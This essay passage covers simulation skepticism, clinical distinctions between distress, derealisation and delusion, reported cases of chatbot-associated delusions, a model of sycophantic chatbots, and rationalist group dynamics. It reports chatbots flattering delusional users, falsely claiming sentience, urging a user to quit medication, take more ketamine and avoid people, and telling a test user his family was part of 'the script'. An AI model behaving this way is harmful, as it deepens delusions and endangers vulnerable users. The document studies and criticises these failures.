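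Friends are harder to reproduce in a simulation than tables, because a program might produce all of a friend's jokes and kindnesses without having any experience. Chalmers does not think that structure alone settles whether something is conscious. Grace Helton argues that simulators may well build worlds with only one conscious person, to save computing power or to avoid causing suffering. Chalmers agrees that living in such a world would be very bad, but he thinks this is because other minds would be missing, not because the person would be mistaken about them. Someone whose friends do have minds has lost very little by believing it for poor reasons.

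Eric Schwitzgebel objects in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) that if we are simulated, we should give a substantial probability to our world being so small or brief that much of what we believe about it is false. He suggests 10%, 50% or 90% without choosing between them. The simulation might contain a single city, so that anyone who left it would stop existing and later reappear with false memories of the trip. Or it might have begun on 1 April 2024 with fossils, photographs and childhood memories already in place.

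Chalmers doubts that simulators could run a convincing city on its own. When he returns to New York from San Francisco, he has detailed memories of the trip, and producing them would take a detailed model of San Francisco. A long video call with Schwitzgebel in California would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel, who would mention other people he knows. Before long the simulators would be running most of the Earth. Schwitzgebel points out that they could avoid this by editing people's memories whenever something didn't fit. Chalmers sets this aside as mind control, a separate worry that doesn't require a simulation. The classification is fair, but it doesn't make memory editing any less likely, and Chalmers admits that code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

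This leaves tiny simulations, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes. They would be cheap, so there might be a million for every large one. But if each large one holds a billion people, there would still be a thousand times as many people in the large ones. With r for the number of tiny simulations per large one, the share of sims who live in tiny ones is

r / (r + 1,000,000,000)

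The chance that a sim is in a tiny simulation is about 0.1% if r is a million, 50% if it is a billion and 99.9% if it is a trillion. Schwitzgebel replies that people today run many small simulations, as games and research projects, but rarely model billions of individuals. Nobody knows what r is, and a little doubt about it can change the result a lot. Someone who is 90% sure that r is a million, and gives the other 10% to a trillion, gets an average chance of about 10%. Chalmers allows at least a one in ten chance for small simulations.

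Chalmers is more cheerful about simulations than Schwitzgebel, but he has more reason to worry about living in a bad one. This follows from multiplying these figures by each philosopher's credence in being simulated. Schwitzgebel's credence is between 0.1% and 1%, so even if 90% of that goes to small simulations, he should give less than 1% to living in one. Chalmers's is at least 25%, so even if only 10% of that goes to small simulations, he should give at least 2.5% to living in one.

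Even then, the worry would not be an ontological crisis. A woman whose brother lives abroad knows what it would mean for him not to exist. It would be terrible news, and she could see that without translating her values.

In *Illusory world skepticism*, Susan Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real but warns that a simulated world could still deceive the people in it. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that fills its simulation with invented laws, a fake history and deceptive AIs. Schneider expects the most advanced civilisations to consist of AIs, so any simulator would probably be an AI, and today's systems are hard to align and sometimes deceive people. She calls the possibility of such deception "a serious epistemic threat", even though its probability may be below 10%.

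Chalmers replies that an AI that intends to deceive us may fail. If Pandora's laws govern the simulation, its inhabitants are right about the laws of their own world and merely ignorant of the world outside. He grants that they could be wrong about many particular things, as people already are. Schneider's evidence also concerns current AI, and we can infer little from it about the character of something able to simulate a universe. Chalmers thinks the bias and misinformation around us count somewhat in Schneider's favour, but humans produce plenty of both on their own.

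Schwitzgebel also argues that even a large and lasting simulation would be a morally worse world, because its makers would have chosen to start a world with plagues and the Holocaust in it, and apparently chosen not to step in. He compares this to a child's death, which is worse when it comes from neglect than from an accident that nobody could foresee. He would rather everything rested on "a large, stable rock". Chalmers answers that this is a problem with any creator, whether or not the world is simulated. He suspects that a creator of our world would be morally imperfect at best, but he isn't sure that this would make things much worse for us. People would have more reason to fear a sudden end, and perhaps some reason to hope for an afterlife.

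How much a person would lose by being simulated depends on what she cares about. A physicist who has spent her life looking for the deepest laws of nature might have found only the rules of a program, and Chalmers's assurance that they are the true laws of her world might not console her. A nurse who wants to ease her patient's pain would lose very little, provided the patient is conscious, even if the simulation contains only their city.

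## Distress, derealisation and delusion, with and without chatbots

The idea that we may be in a simulation can keep someone awake at night even if they would lose very little by its being true. Most of the people it troubles are probably just frightened, but some feel that their surroundings are fake, and a few become certain of it and stop eating. Any of them might begin by remarking that we may be in a simulation, so the remark alone doesn't show whether someone is frightened and may need a friend, or is certain and may need a hospital.

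### What clinicians mean by the terms

Existential distress is fear, grief or loss of purpose over questions about death, meaning or the nature of reality. It isn't a psychiatric diagnosis. It can be severe and can turn into depression or an anxiety disorder, but many healthy people go through it.

Derealisation is the feeling that the world is unreal or dreamlike. It often comes with depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from one's own mind or body. *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions in Individuals With Depersonalization* describes derealisation as continuing "despite intact reality testing", meaning that the person knows the world is real even though it doesn't feel that way. A former student quoted in Scientific American's *When Things Feel Unreal, Is That a Delusion or an Insight?* has had derealisation since childhood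 and compares it to a glass wall between her and everything else.

Brief episodes of depersonalisation or derealisation are very common. *Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* reports that about 70% of people have one at some point in their lives, as do about 66% of people going through a traumatic event. The disorder is much rarer, and doctors diagnose it when the experiences persist or recur and cause real distress or interfere with work or relationships. *Evidence-based treatment for Depersonalisation-derealisation Disorder (DPRD)* reports that it affects between 1% and 2.4% of the population and is often chronic. It usually starts before age 25, when many people also first encounter the simulation argument.

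Obsessive rumination is a feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). An obsession is an unwanted thought that keeps returning and causes anxiety. The person tries to get rid of it with a thought or action, such as going over an argument again to be sure. For a diagnosis, these thoughts and responses have to take up a lot of time, typically more than an hour a day, or cause serious distress or impairment.

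A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not explain. It is one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic disorder, affects roughly one person in 300, according to the World Health Organization. Derealisation disorder is perhaps three to seven times as common, and someone who mentions that the world feels fake is much more likely to be having a passing episode than to have either disorder.

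Whether a belief is a delusion depends on how the person holds it, so a delusion can be true. If we live in a simulation, a man who became certain of it because of a number plate would be right by luck and would still need help.

The definition could also seem to cover many stubborn people with strong political opinions. Psychiatrists deal with this partly by treating psychotic symptoms as a matter of degree, with no sharp point at which an odd belief becomes an illness. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, describe a range from common, fleeting odd experiences to rare, highly distressing delusions held with great conviction.

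### Four people who say the same thing

Suppose a philosopher says that we may be in a simulation, meaning that she thinks the probability is about 25%. She can explain which premises her estimate depends on, and she would lower it to nearly zero if someone proved that no program can be conscious. She teaches her classes and sleeps well. None of this is a symptom, even if her neighbours find her view strange.

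A student says the same thing after reading about the argument on a Sunday night. By Wednesday he can't concentrate, and he asks his friends whether there is a good reply. If a long conversation and a few nights' sleep settle him, he had existential distress. But suppose he instead spends three hours every night rereading the same objections. Each time he feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether he has missed something and starts again. That looks much more like OCD, and sending him another objection may only give him something else to check.

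For a third person, the sentence describes a feeling. Her kitchen looks like a film set, her mother's voice seems to come from far away, and the simulation argument is the best description she has found for this. If someone asks whether her mother is real, she says "of course", and that this is why the feeling is so horrible. She may fear that she is going mad. A lower estimate of the probability that we live in a simulation wouldn't help her, because she never believed the world was fake.

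The fourth person is certain that the people running the program have chosen him, and he takes three red cars in a row as a message from them. When his brother points out that red cars are common, he concludes that his brother is part of the program too. He has hardly slept for a week. He reinterprets contrary evidence to fit his belief, which also gives him a special role that appears nowhere in Bostrom's argument.

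Real people move between these cases. The student may develop derealisation if he stops sleeping, and some people with OCD stop recognising that their fears are excessive. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* found 49 studies of depersonalisation and derealisation, in settings that included panic disorder, OCD, trauma and academic stress. The Scientific American essay describes a bad drug trip in 1981 that left its writer convinced that existence was the fever dream of an insane god. For months the world seemed as flimsy as images on a screen. He came to value these feelings because they stop him from taking life for granted, though he rejects any philosophy that makes other people's suffering matter less.

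He wonders whether derealisation inspired the simulation hypothesis and similar ideas. Perhaps it inspired a few, but that wouldn't count against Bostrom's premises.

### Which way the causation runs

When someone reads about simulations and then falls ill, the idea may have harmed them. Or the illness may already have been developing, and the person took up the idea because it fitted their symptoms. Lost sleep, drugs or stress may also have caused both the illness and the interest in simulations.

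The "Truman Show" delusion is the best-known example of an idea becoming part of an illness. In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, a man discovers that his whole life is a television programme and that everyone he knows is an actor. *The "Truman Show" Delusion* (2012), by the psychiatrist Joel Gold and his brother Ian, a philosopher, describes a small series of patients who believed that others were filming and broadcasting their lives. One went to New York after the attacks of September 2001 to check that the World Trade Center had really fallen, because he suspected that the attacks were a twist in his show. Fears of being watched and deceived are much older than the film, and earlier patients blamed demons or radio waves, so the film probably supplied new details for an existing kind of delusion.

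The cases alone can't prove that The Truman Show caused psychosis. If the film made people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, psychosis should have become more common after its release in 1998. If it only shaped the content of delusions, the number of patients should have stayed about the same while more of them talked about cameras. Researchers could make the same comparison for delusions about living in a simulation, but they would need good records of how many patients there were and what they believed.

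The order of events also helps. If a person stopped sleeping two weeks before he first read about simulations, the reading can't have started the insomnia. People remember the order badly after a breakdown, though a dated chat log can settle some of it. Researchers could get better evidence by questioning a large group of young adults before they encounter the idea and following them for several years. Nobody seems to have done this for the simulation argument.

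No ethics committee would allow the most direct test, which would be to expose people chosen at random to a disturbing idea for months and see how many fell ill. The nearest experiments concern free will. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had students read either a passage claiming that free will is an illusion or a neutral one. The students then did arithmetic on a computer that showed the answer unless they pressed a key in time. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear more often, which the experimenters counted as cheating.

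This became a popular example of a philosophical idea doing harm, but later evidence is much less alarming. Genschow and colleagues (2023) combined 145 experiments in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. They found that such passages weaken belief in free will somewhat, but found little evidence that they affect behaviour after allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

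That is decent evidence that one short reading of an unsettling idea does not change how an average student behaves, but weak evidence about rare and serious harm. If an idea caused a breakdown in one reader in 1,000, an experiment with 100 readers would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such reader. Reading a passage for a few minutes is also very different from thinking about little else for months.

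The three explanations can be true of the same person. Sotala's account of feeling guilty before he had heard of AI risk fits the view that prior vulnerability explains much of the distress. Some of the breakdowns reported in AI risk communities had several causes. A frightening idea may keep someone awake, and the lack of sleep may then make the idea more convincing.

### Eugene Torres and the simulation

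Chatbots have made these questions more urgent, because a person can discuss an idea with one at any hour and it rarely shows boredom or worry. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. He had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about "the simulation theory" that May, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), The Star's reprint of the opening of her article.

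ChatGPT's replies became strange. One, quoted by Longreads (2025), told him "This world wasn't built for you" and added that the world was meant to contain him and had failed. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. After he told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking, it instructed him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have as little contact with people as possible. He complied. When he asked whether he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it with his whole soul, ChatGPT replied that he would not fall. He survived, and *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions.

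Hill wrote that Torres had no history of mental illness that might have explained this. The blogger John Gruber (2025) is sceptical, pointing out that someone with prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine doesn't sound entirely stable to begin with, and that it was Torres who brought up the simulation.

Gruber is right that nobody can tell from this story whether Torres would have become ill without ChatGPT. But anxiety and insomnia are common, and few people who have them come to believe they can fly. Ketamine is a dissociative drug that can produce feelings of unreality by itself, and suddenly stopping sleeping pills can ruin sleep. Drugs and sleep loss are therefore plausible causes, but the chatbot had recommended both taking more ketamine and stopping the pills. That advice very probably made the episode worse, whatever started it.

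Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto, also came to believe that he was living in a simulation after talking to ChatGPT. He stopped eating, began to doubt that the people around him were real, and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward.

Other chatbots have given replies like ChatGPT's. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers sent several chatbots messages from an invented user, Lee, who had a delusion involving simulation theory. When Lee wanted a letter explaining himself to his family, Gemini replied that they were "deeply embedded in the script" and would mistake the truth for a mental breakdown. Grok praised his readiness to leave his body behind. Gemini's reply is especially worrying because it gives a user like Lee a reason to ignore the people most likely to get him to a doctor.

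### What the counts can and can't establish

Stories like these can't show how often this happens. The Human Line Project, a group that collects reports of harm from chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, but it only counts cases that people chose to report, and nobody knows how many others there were.

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pairs this with the company's claim of 800 million weekly users. Together the figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

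OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the condition is so rare. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users really show such signs. If the system catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, it will report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and three of those seven will be mistakes.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. If schizophrenia is as common among its users as in the world at large, more than 2.5 million of them have it, so 560,000 users might show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week even if chatbots had no effect. The figure is also consistent with chatbots making many of those people worse. It does show how many vulnerable people may be affected by how ChatGPT answers them.

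At Aarhus University in Denmark, Søren Østergaard and his colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Futurism reports that they found 181 notes mentioning chatbots. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, most often by worsening delusions, and Fortune (2026) adds that in 32 cases the chatbot had eased loneliness. Those numbers are closer than most headlines about the study suggest, although easing loneliness hardly makes up for worsening psychosis. Both counts are probably too low, because they depend on a patient mentioning a chatbot and a clinician writing it down.

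In their preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT", kept the patients with psychosis, and had three people read the notes. Of the 73 patients they kept, 28 seemed to have had psychosis involving a chatbot and 17 had used one harmlessly. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. Their delusions were much like the Truman Show delusion, but with AI as the subject.

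Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 patients received mental health care at the centre, so the 28 are about one in 7,700. In 18 of them, the chatbot had amplified ideas that were already distorted. *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

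Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. Chatbots may be most dangerous early in an illness, when a person's beliefs are still forming. But the affected patients were also younger, and young people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode.

The preprint highlights that most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible, because more than half of the period searched came after the release and the number of people using ChatGPT was growing quickly.

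Detailed case reports show how hard it is to isolate one cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off his episode. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a girl of 13 who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. A chatbot had been hinting for months that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and a cold, and had not slept for a week.

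Her hallucinations are unusual among these cases. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 media reports for *Lancet Psychiatry* and found evidence of delusions but none of the other symptoms of psychosis. He therefore prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. He thinks it is still unclear whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no earlier vulnerability. That seems right on the evidence so far, and it will always be hard to establish that someone had no earlier vulnerability, because people often discover theirs only through a first episode.

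Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, which avoids relying on doctors' notes. They gave 952 people a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. High scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot, but 22% of those who had tried one used it several times a day, against 10% of low scorers. They were also more likely to agree with odd statements about AI:

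| Statement | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| "I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI" | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| "AI communicates things to me that only I can understand" | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| "AI systems use data from their users to influence world events" | 27.0% | 10.6% |

The survey measured people only once, so it can't show whether heavy use leads to symptoms or the reverse. Some of the overlap also comes from the questions themselves, because a person who tends to find secret messages will find them in a chatbot as well as on television. Someone could also agree with the last statement in the table because of what they read in a newspaper.

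*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is the best source on what happens inside the conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, an average of more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Because the study included only people who reported harm, with no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, it can't show what starts a delusional spiral.

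OpenAI's own tests suggest that better training helps. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, although pairs of clinicians agreed on what counted as undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a test by an outside team, in which psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones. Every version they tested gave inappropriate replies too often, and the free version was the worst. Neither test followed patients to see how they fared.

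### A model of a flattering chatbot

People usually suspect that these cases are caused by sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons well.

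In the model a user wonders whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are dangerous. In fact it is false. She starts at 50% and has up to 100 exchanges with a chatbot, each of which has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing it at random according to her credence. At 70% she voices belief in the claim seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two facts from the world. Each has a 40% chance of favouring the false claim and a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
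3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and it makes something up if neither fact will do. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always honest.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the simulated user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

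Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%. One reply for the claim takes her from 50% to 60%, and she passes 99% once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. With an honest chatbot, the chance that she ever passes 99% is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Flattery changes the odds because her opinion now affects the evidence. Once she voices the false claim every time, a chatbot that flatters in 60% of its replies will support it in

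0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

of them, compared with 0.4 for an honest one. By the same arithmetic, any chatbot that flatters more than one time in six will tend to push her further from the truth at that point. An earlier study that Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% in leading models. In the simulations, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot even when π was 0.1, and at π = 1 they happened half the time. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to her opinion, did less damage at every level.

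The first remedy they tested was to stop the chatbot from making anything up, though it could still choose which fact to report. This reduced the number of spirals but did not end them. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of favouring the false claim, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. In those cases the chatbot can support her mistake without lying.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter. This informed user starts with no idea how often it does so, and works out that rate, π, together with whether the claim is true. She did far better. When flattery was very frequent, she noticed it and stopped trusting the replies. But for π between 0.1 and 0.5, where flattery is harder to spot, spirals were still more common than with an honest chatbot.

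Combining the two remedies had an odd result. The flattering chatbot that told only the truth did more harm to an informed user than the one that made things up, probably because the careful selection of true facts is harder to detect.

The title's claim about ideal Bayesians needs some care. The first user follows Bayes' rule but is certain, wrongly, that the chatbot never flatters, so it isn't very surprising that she reaches false conclusions. The danger to the informed user is small. If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she will be wrong only about once in every hundred times that she becomes 99% sure. So, averaged over all the levels of flattery she thought possible, the chance of a false claim ever taking her to 99% is no more than about 1%. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase can be slight, but they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on why slight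 risks matter: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

Their user also hears from nobody but the chatbot. Suppose an honest friend gave her one fact for every reply she got from the chatbot. If the chatbot flattered her 60% of the time but never lied, the friend's facts would outweigh its bias and her beliefs would move back towards the truth. The facts would not be enough if the chatbot could also make things up. This calculation is crude, but it suggests why it is so dangerous for a chatbot to advise someone to avoid other people.

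The model produces a confident mistake, which is less than a clinical delusion. The user still responds to evidence, so if her chatbot became honest, she would return to 50% after about 60 more replies on average. Torres eventually questioned his chatbot and recovered. But both he and Allan Brooks, who came to believe with ChatGPT's encouragement that he had made a great mathematical discovery, suspected flattery at some point and carried on for a while anyway. The model explains how a false belief can grow, but not why some people hold on to one after they have seen what produced it. It also leaves out sleep, drugs and fear.

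### Signs that someone needs professional help

An unusual belief is a poor warning sign by itself, as the philosopher shows. Changes in how a person lives are better ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical paper on chatbot safety, describes people who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It lists several changes that may come first, and most of them would be worth noticing in someone who had never used a chatbot:

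- They use the chatbot compulsively.
- Their sleep is disrupted.
- They withdraw from other people.
- Their attention narrows until little else interests them.

The diagnostic manual's threshold for derealisation is a sensible guide to when to see a doctor. An occasional spell when someone is tired or stressed doesn't need treatment, but spells that keep returning, frighten the person or interfere with work or friendships do. A worry about simulations that takes up hours of every day also needs treatment.

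Some signs call for a prompt appointment even if the person feels fine, since people with psychosis or mania often do. These signs include hearing voices and a new certainty that messages in the news or from a chatbot are meant for them alone, that they have a special mission, or that family members are impostors or part of a plot. A clinician will want to know about any chatbot use and whether it has affected the person's daily life. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* covers both. Bringing the chat log helps, if the person agrees, because it records what they believed and when.

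If someone talks about suicide, thinks they can fly or can't die, hears voices telling them to hurt someone, or has stopped eating or sleeping altogether, whoever is with them should stay with them and call the emergency services. In the United States, people in a crisis can also call or text 988 at any hour. Nobody should stop or change a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice. Anyone who has already done so should call a doctor or pharmacist that day, because suddenly stopping some sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs can be dangerous.

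## How communities around AI risk affect their members' judgement

A person who is losing sleep over an idea and thinking about little else is often the last to notice. Friends may notice sooner, unless the same idea is keeping them awake too. Many friends of people worried about AI belong to the rationalist or effective altruism communities, which overlap. The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts on clear thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its main forum is LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, some of whom choose to work on AI risk.

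Hume complained that nobody would join him in his doubts. A newcomer to AI risk can find company within days, and mostly it does her good. But rationalists have also produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, according to Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Four groups matter most here:

- **Leverage Research** was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. It broke into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.
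- **Black Lotus** was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a domineering leader and a world view based partly on a role-playing game.
- **The Zizians** are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom the authorities link to six deaths.
- **Benton House**, the first rationalist group house, was also intense but turned out well.

Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with groups like these, including former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably made people franker, but they also make the article an insider's account.

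### Isolation from outsiders

People judge whether a belief is reasonable partly by whether others share it. Suppose a woman gives an argument even odds of being sound, and any friend who checks it properly will accept it 80% of the time if it is sound and 40% of the time if it is flawed. Four friends she respects all accept it. If each checked it separately, the odds that it is sound rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If one checked it and the other three took his word for it, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%, even though she sees the same agreement.

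The leader of Black Lotus exploited this, according to Brennan. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader consulted a few of the others, then sent whoever took his side to talk to the objector. If each of four followers had a 30% chance of siding with him, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. So the objector would usually hear a sincere defence of the leader, even if most of the group thought he was wrong. The chatbot that misled its user by choosing among true facts worked in much the same way.

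A group can become isolated without anyone planning it. Leverage's researchers lived together to save money, dated one another and gradually lost touch with everyone else. Other rationalists made this worse without meaning to. Because they disapproved of Leverage, its researchers had to defend their work at parties, so the researchers went to fewer of them.

Members can also cut themselves off from their families. In the discussion under Salamon's essay, Ben Pace recalls telling his family that the world might end and that he should do something about it. They thought it sounded mad and ignored it. For a long time he couldn't discuss politics with his mother, because she didn't reason from first principles. During this time he made the closest friends of his life. He later realised that his parents also did things because it was right to do them, and that they understood him when he explained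 his choices that way.

Someone who works on AI risk needs both family and colleagues who share her concern. Her colleagues can find the weak premise in a forecast, which most families can't do. A brother who has never read a forecast can only say that it sounds silly, but he is more likely than her colleagues to notice that she has stopped returning calls.

### Dependence for work and housing

Leverage provided its researchers with meals and transport, and handled their post. When its psychological sessions left people in crisis, it looked after them. It could be a researcher's employer, landlord, therapist and social circle all at once, and some of those who left found themselves helpless.

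In a bucket error, someone mistakenly treats separate questions as connected. Leverage had actually connected such questions, so a researcher who decided that its theory of the mind was wrong might lose her job, her home and most of her friends in the same month. People find it hard to give up a theory even when nothing else depends on it, and those potential losses would make it harder.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences. One major difference is whether they feel secure enough to object or leave. The people who join are often the least secure, because they are unemployed, ill, or cut off by their families, as many transgender people are. Sotala reports a similar remark that self-improvement communities attract the "walking wounded". He suspects that a system promising mathematically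 correct ways to think and act appeals most to people who badly want control.

Kindness can also prolong the harm. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who were struggling from one research group to another. As a result, both people the theory was hurting and people who were hurting their colleagues stayed on.

The same kind of support can also make a person more independent. Pace stopped worrying so much about his grades once he realised that the trust he had built among rationalists and effective altruists could get him work he cared about. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the rationalists. He learned to program at Benton House, and he now earns his living as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. Programmers can get a job almost anywhere, whereas Leverage trained its people in its own methods for mapping the mind, which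 were probably much less useful to any other employer.

### High stakes and unusual demands

If humanity's survival is at stake, almost any sacrifice can look small. The leader of Black Lotus made this kind of argument without relying on AI. He convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so no amount of time, money or attention was too much to give him. This is close to Pascal's mugging, because he could always promise a benefit large enough to outweigh the sacrifice, and the main evidence for it was his own word.

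Sometimes the pressure comes from a community's expectations. In a comment on Salamon's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he has met many people who think it is right to lose ordinary pleasures and values, and who think less of anyone who hasn't. Another commenter, Rose Hadshar, describes how, faced with her partner's arguments for effective altruism, she thought she had to either say she didn't care that more children would die of malaria or give in. She gave in, took a job she disliked and spent much of her free time promoting a movement that didn't excite her. It hadn't occurred to her that she could say she was still unhappy with the argument, didn't know why, and wouldn't change her mind yet. She stopped after reading D. H. Lawrence's novel *Women in Love*, which convinced her that life was too short to be miserable. She later returned to similar work because she wanted to.

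People who can't contribute directly may be in more danger than those who can. Most people lack the skills for AI research or policy, and Brennan thinks the Sequences particularly attract people who are too unwell or disorganised to acquire those skills. Someone who believes that her procrastination is helping to doom humanity will do almost anything to cure it, and ten hours of painful talk about her motives can feel like work on AI risk.

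High stakes can also help. Blume remembers waking up tired at Benton House and telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. His mood improved greatly, although he thinks nobody can live like that for ever. His grand purpose led him to an ordinary task with a result he could check. Believing the stakes were so high seems to have destroyed some other people's sense of proportion. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that they came to see tiny matters as enormous and enormous ones as small, until a gunfight with the police was on the same level as an argument about the dishes.

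### Deference to a few thinkers

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, described to Brennan how distrust of experts can go wrong. Rationalists often think that society is badly mistaken about important things, such as whether to build self-improving AI, and conclude that they should work things out for themselves. Some of them then reason worse than the experts they rejected.

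Others realise that they can't do better alone, and look for someone who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," Taylor said. A university professor has rivals who are keen to point out her mistakes, but the leader of a group house may not. People who rely on such a leader give up both their own judgement and society's usual ways of catching mistakes.

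Nobody can check everything, so the usual remedy for deferring badly is to defer more carefully. Newcomers surrounded by specialists have an advantage over people working alone, because they can defer on single points, as Kokotajlo did with one input to his forecast. Brennan notes that effective altruists defer to their seniors a great deal, and thinks the only result is some poorly thought-out opinions about charities. That seems too generous, because a mistake by a respected senior could misdirect many careers at once, though even that would be far less serious than violence.

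Taking an idea on trust becomes more dangerous when people act on it. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even when that breaks the usual rules. Brennan credits these habits with early and correct warnings about COVID-19 and AI, but also points out that the results of ordinary behaviour are known because many people have already tried it. Someone who follows an unusual theory has no such record to rely on, and if she has taken the theory on trust, she may not know where it is weak.

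Thinkers can't entirely prevent cults from forming around their ideas. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Brennan's interviewees still said that his Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can become brilliant, happy and important to humanity's future.

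### Reality-masking puzzles

Salamon uses "puzzle" to mean anything that gets a person to tinker, that is, to try things, see what happens and adjust. A child building with Lego is tinkering, and learns how bricks balance. In what she calls a "reality-masking puzzle", the tinkering rewards people for hiding something from themselves or others, so they end up knowing less.

Her example comes from her early days as a maths tutor. She wanted to explain things clearly, and she judged whether she had by how her students responded. Without intending to, she learned to get them to act as if they understood. A tutor might, for instance, ask "Does that make sense?" in a bright voice, and the student nods, which relieves them both. The tutor starts using that voice more often, and the student learns that nodding ends the awkwardness. Neither is deliberately lying, but after a few months the tutor is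 confident that she explains things well, even though the student still can't do fractions.

Rationalisation happens within one person, who argues herself into a conclusion she already wanted. Salamon wanted a similar concept for self-deception that several people produce together, so hers is useful for thinking about groups. A charity and its donors could easily train each other into this kind of self-deception.

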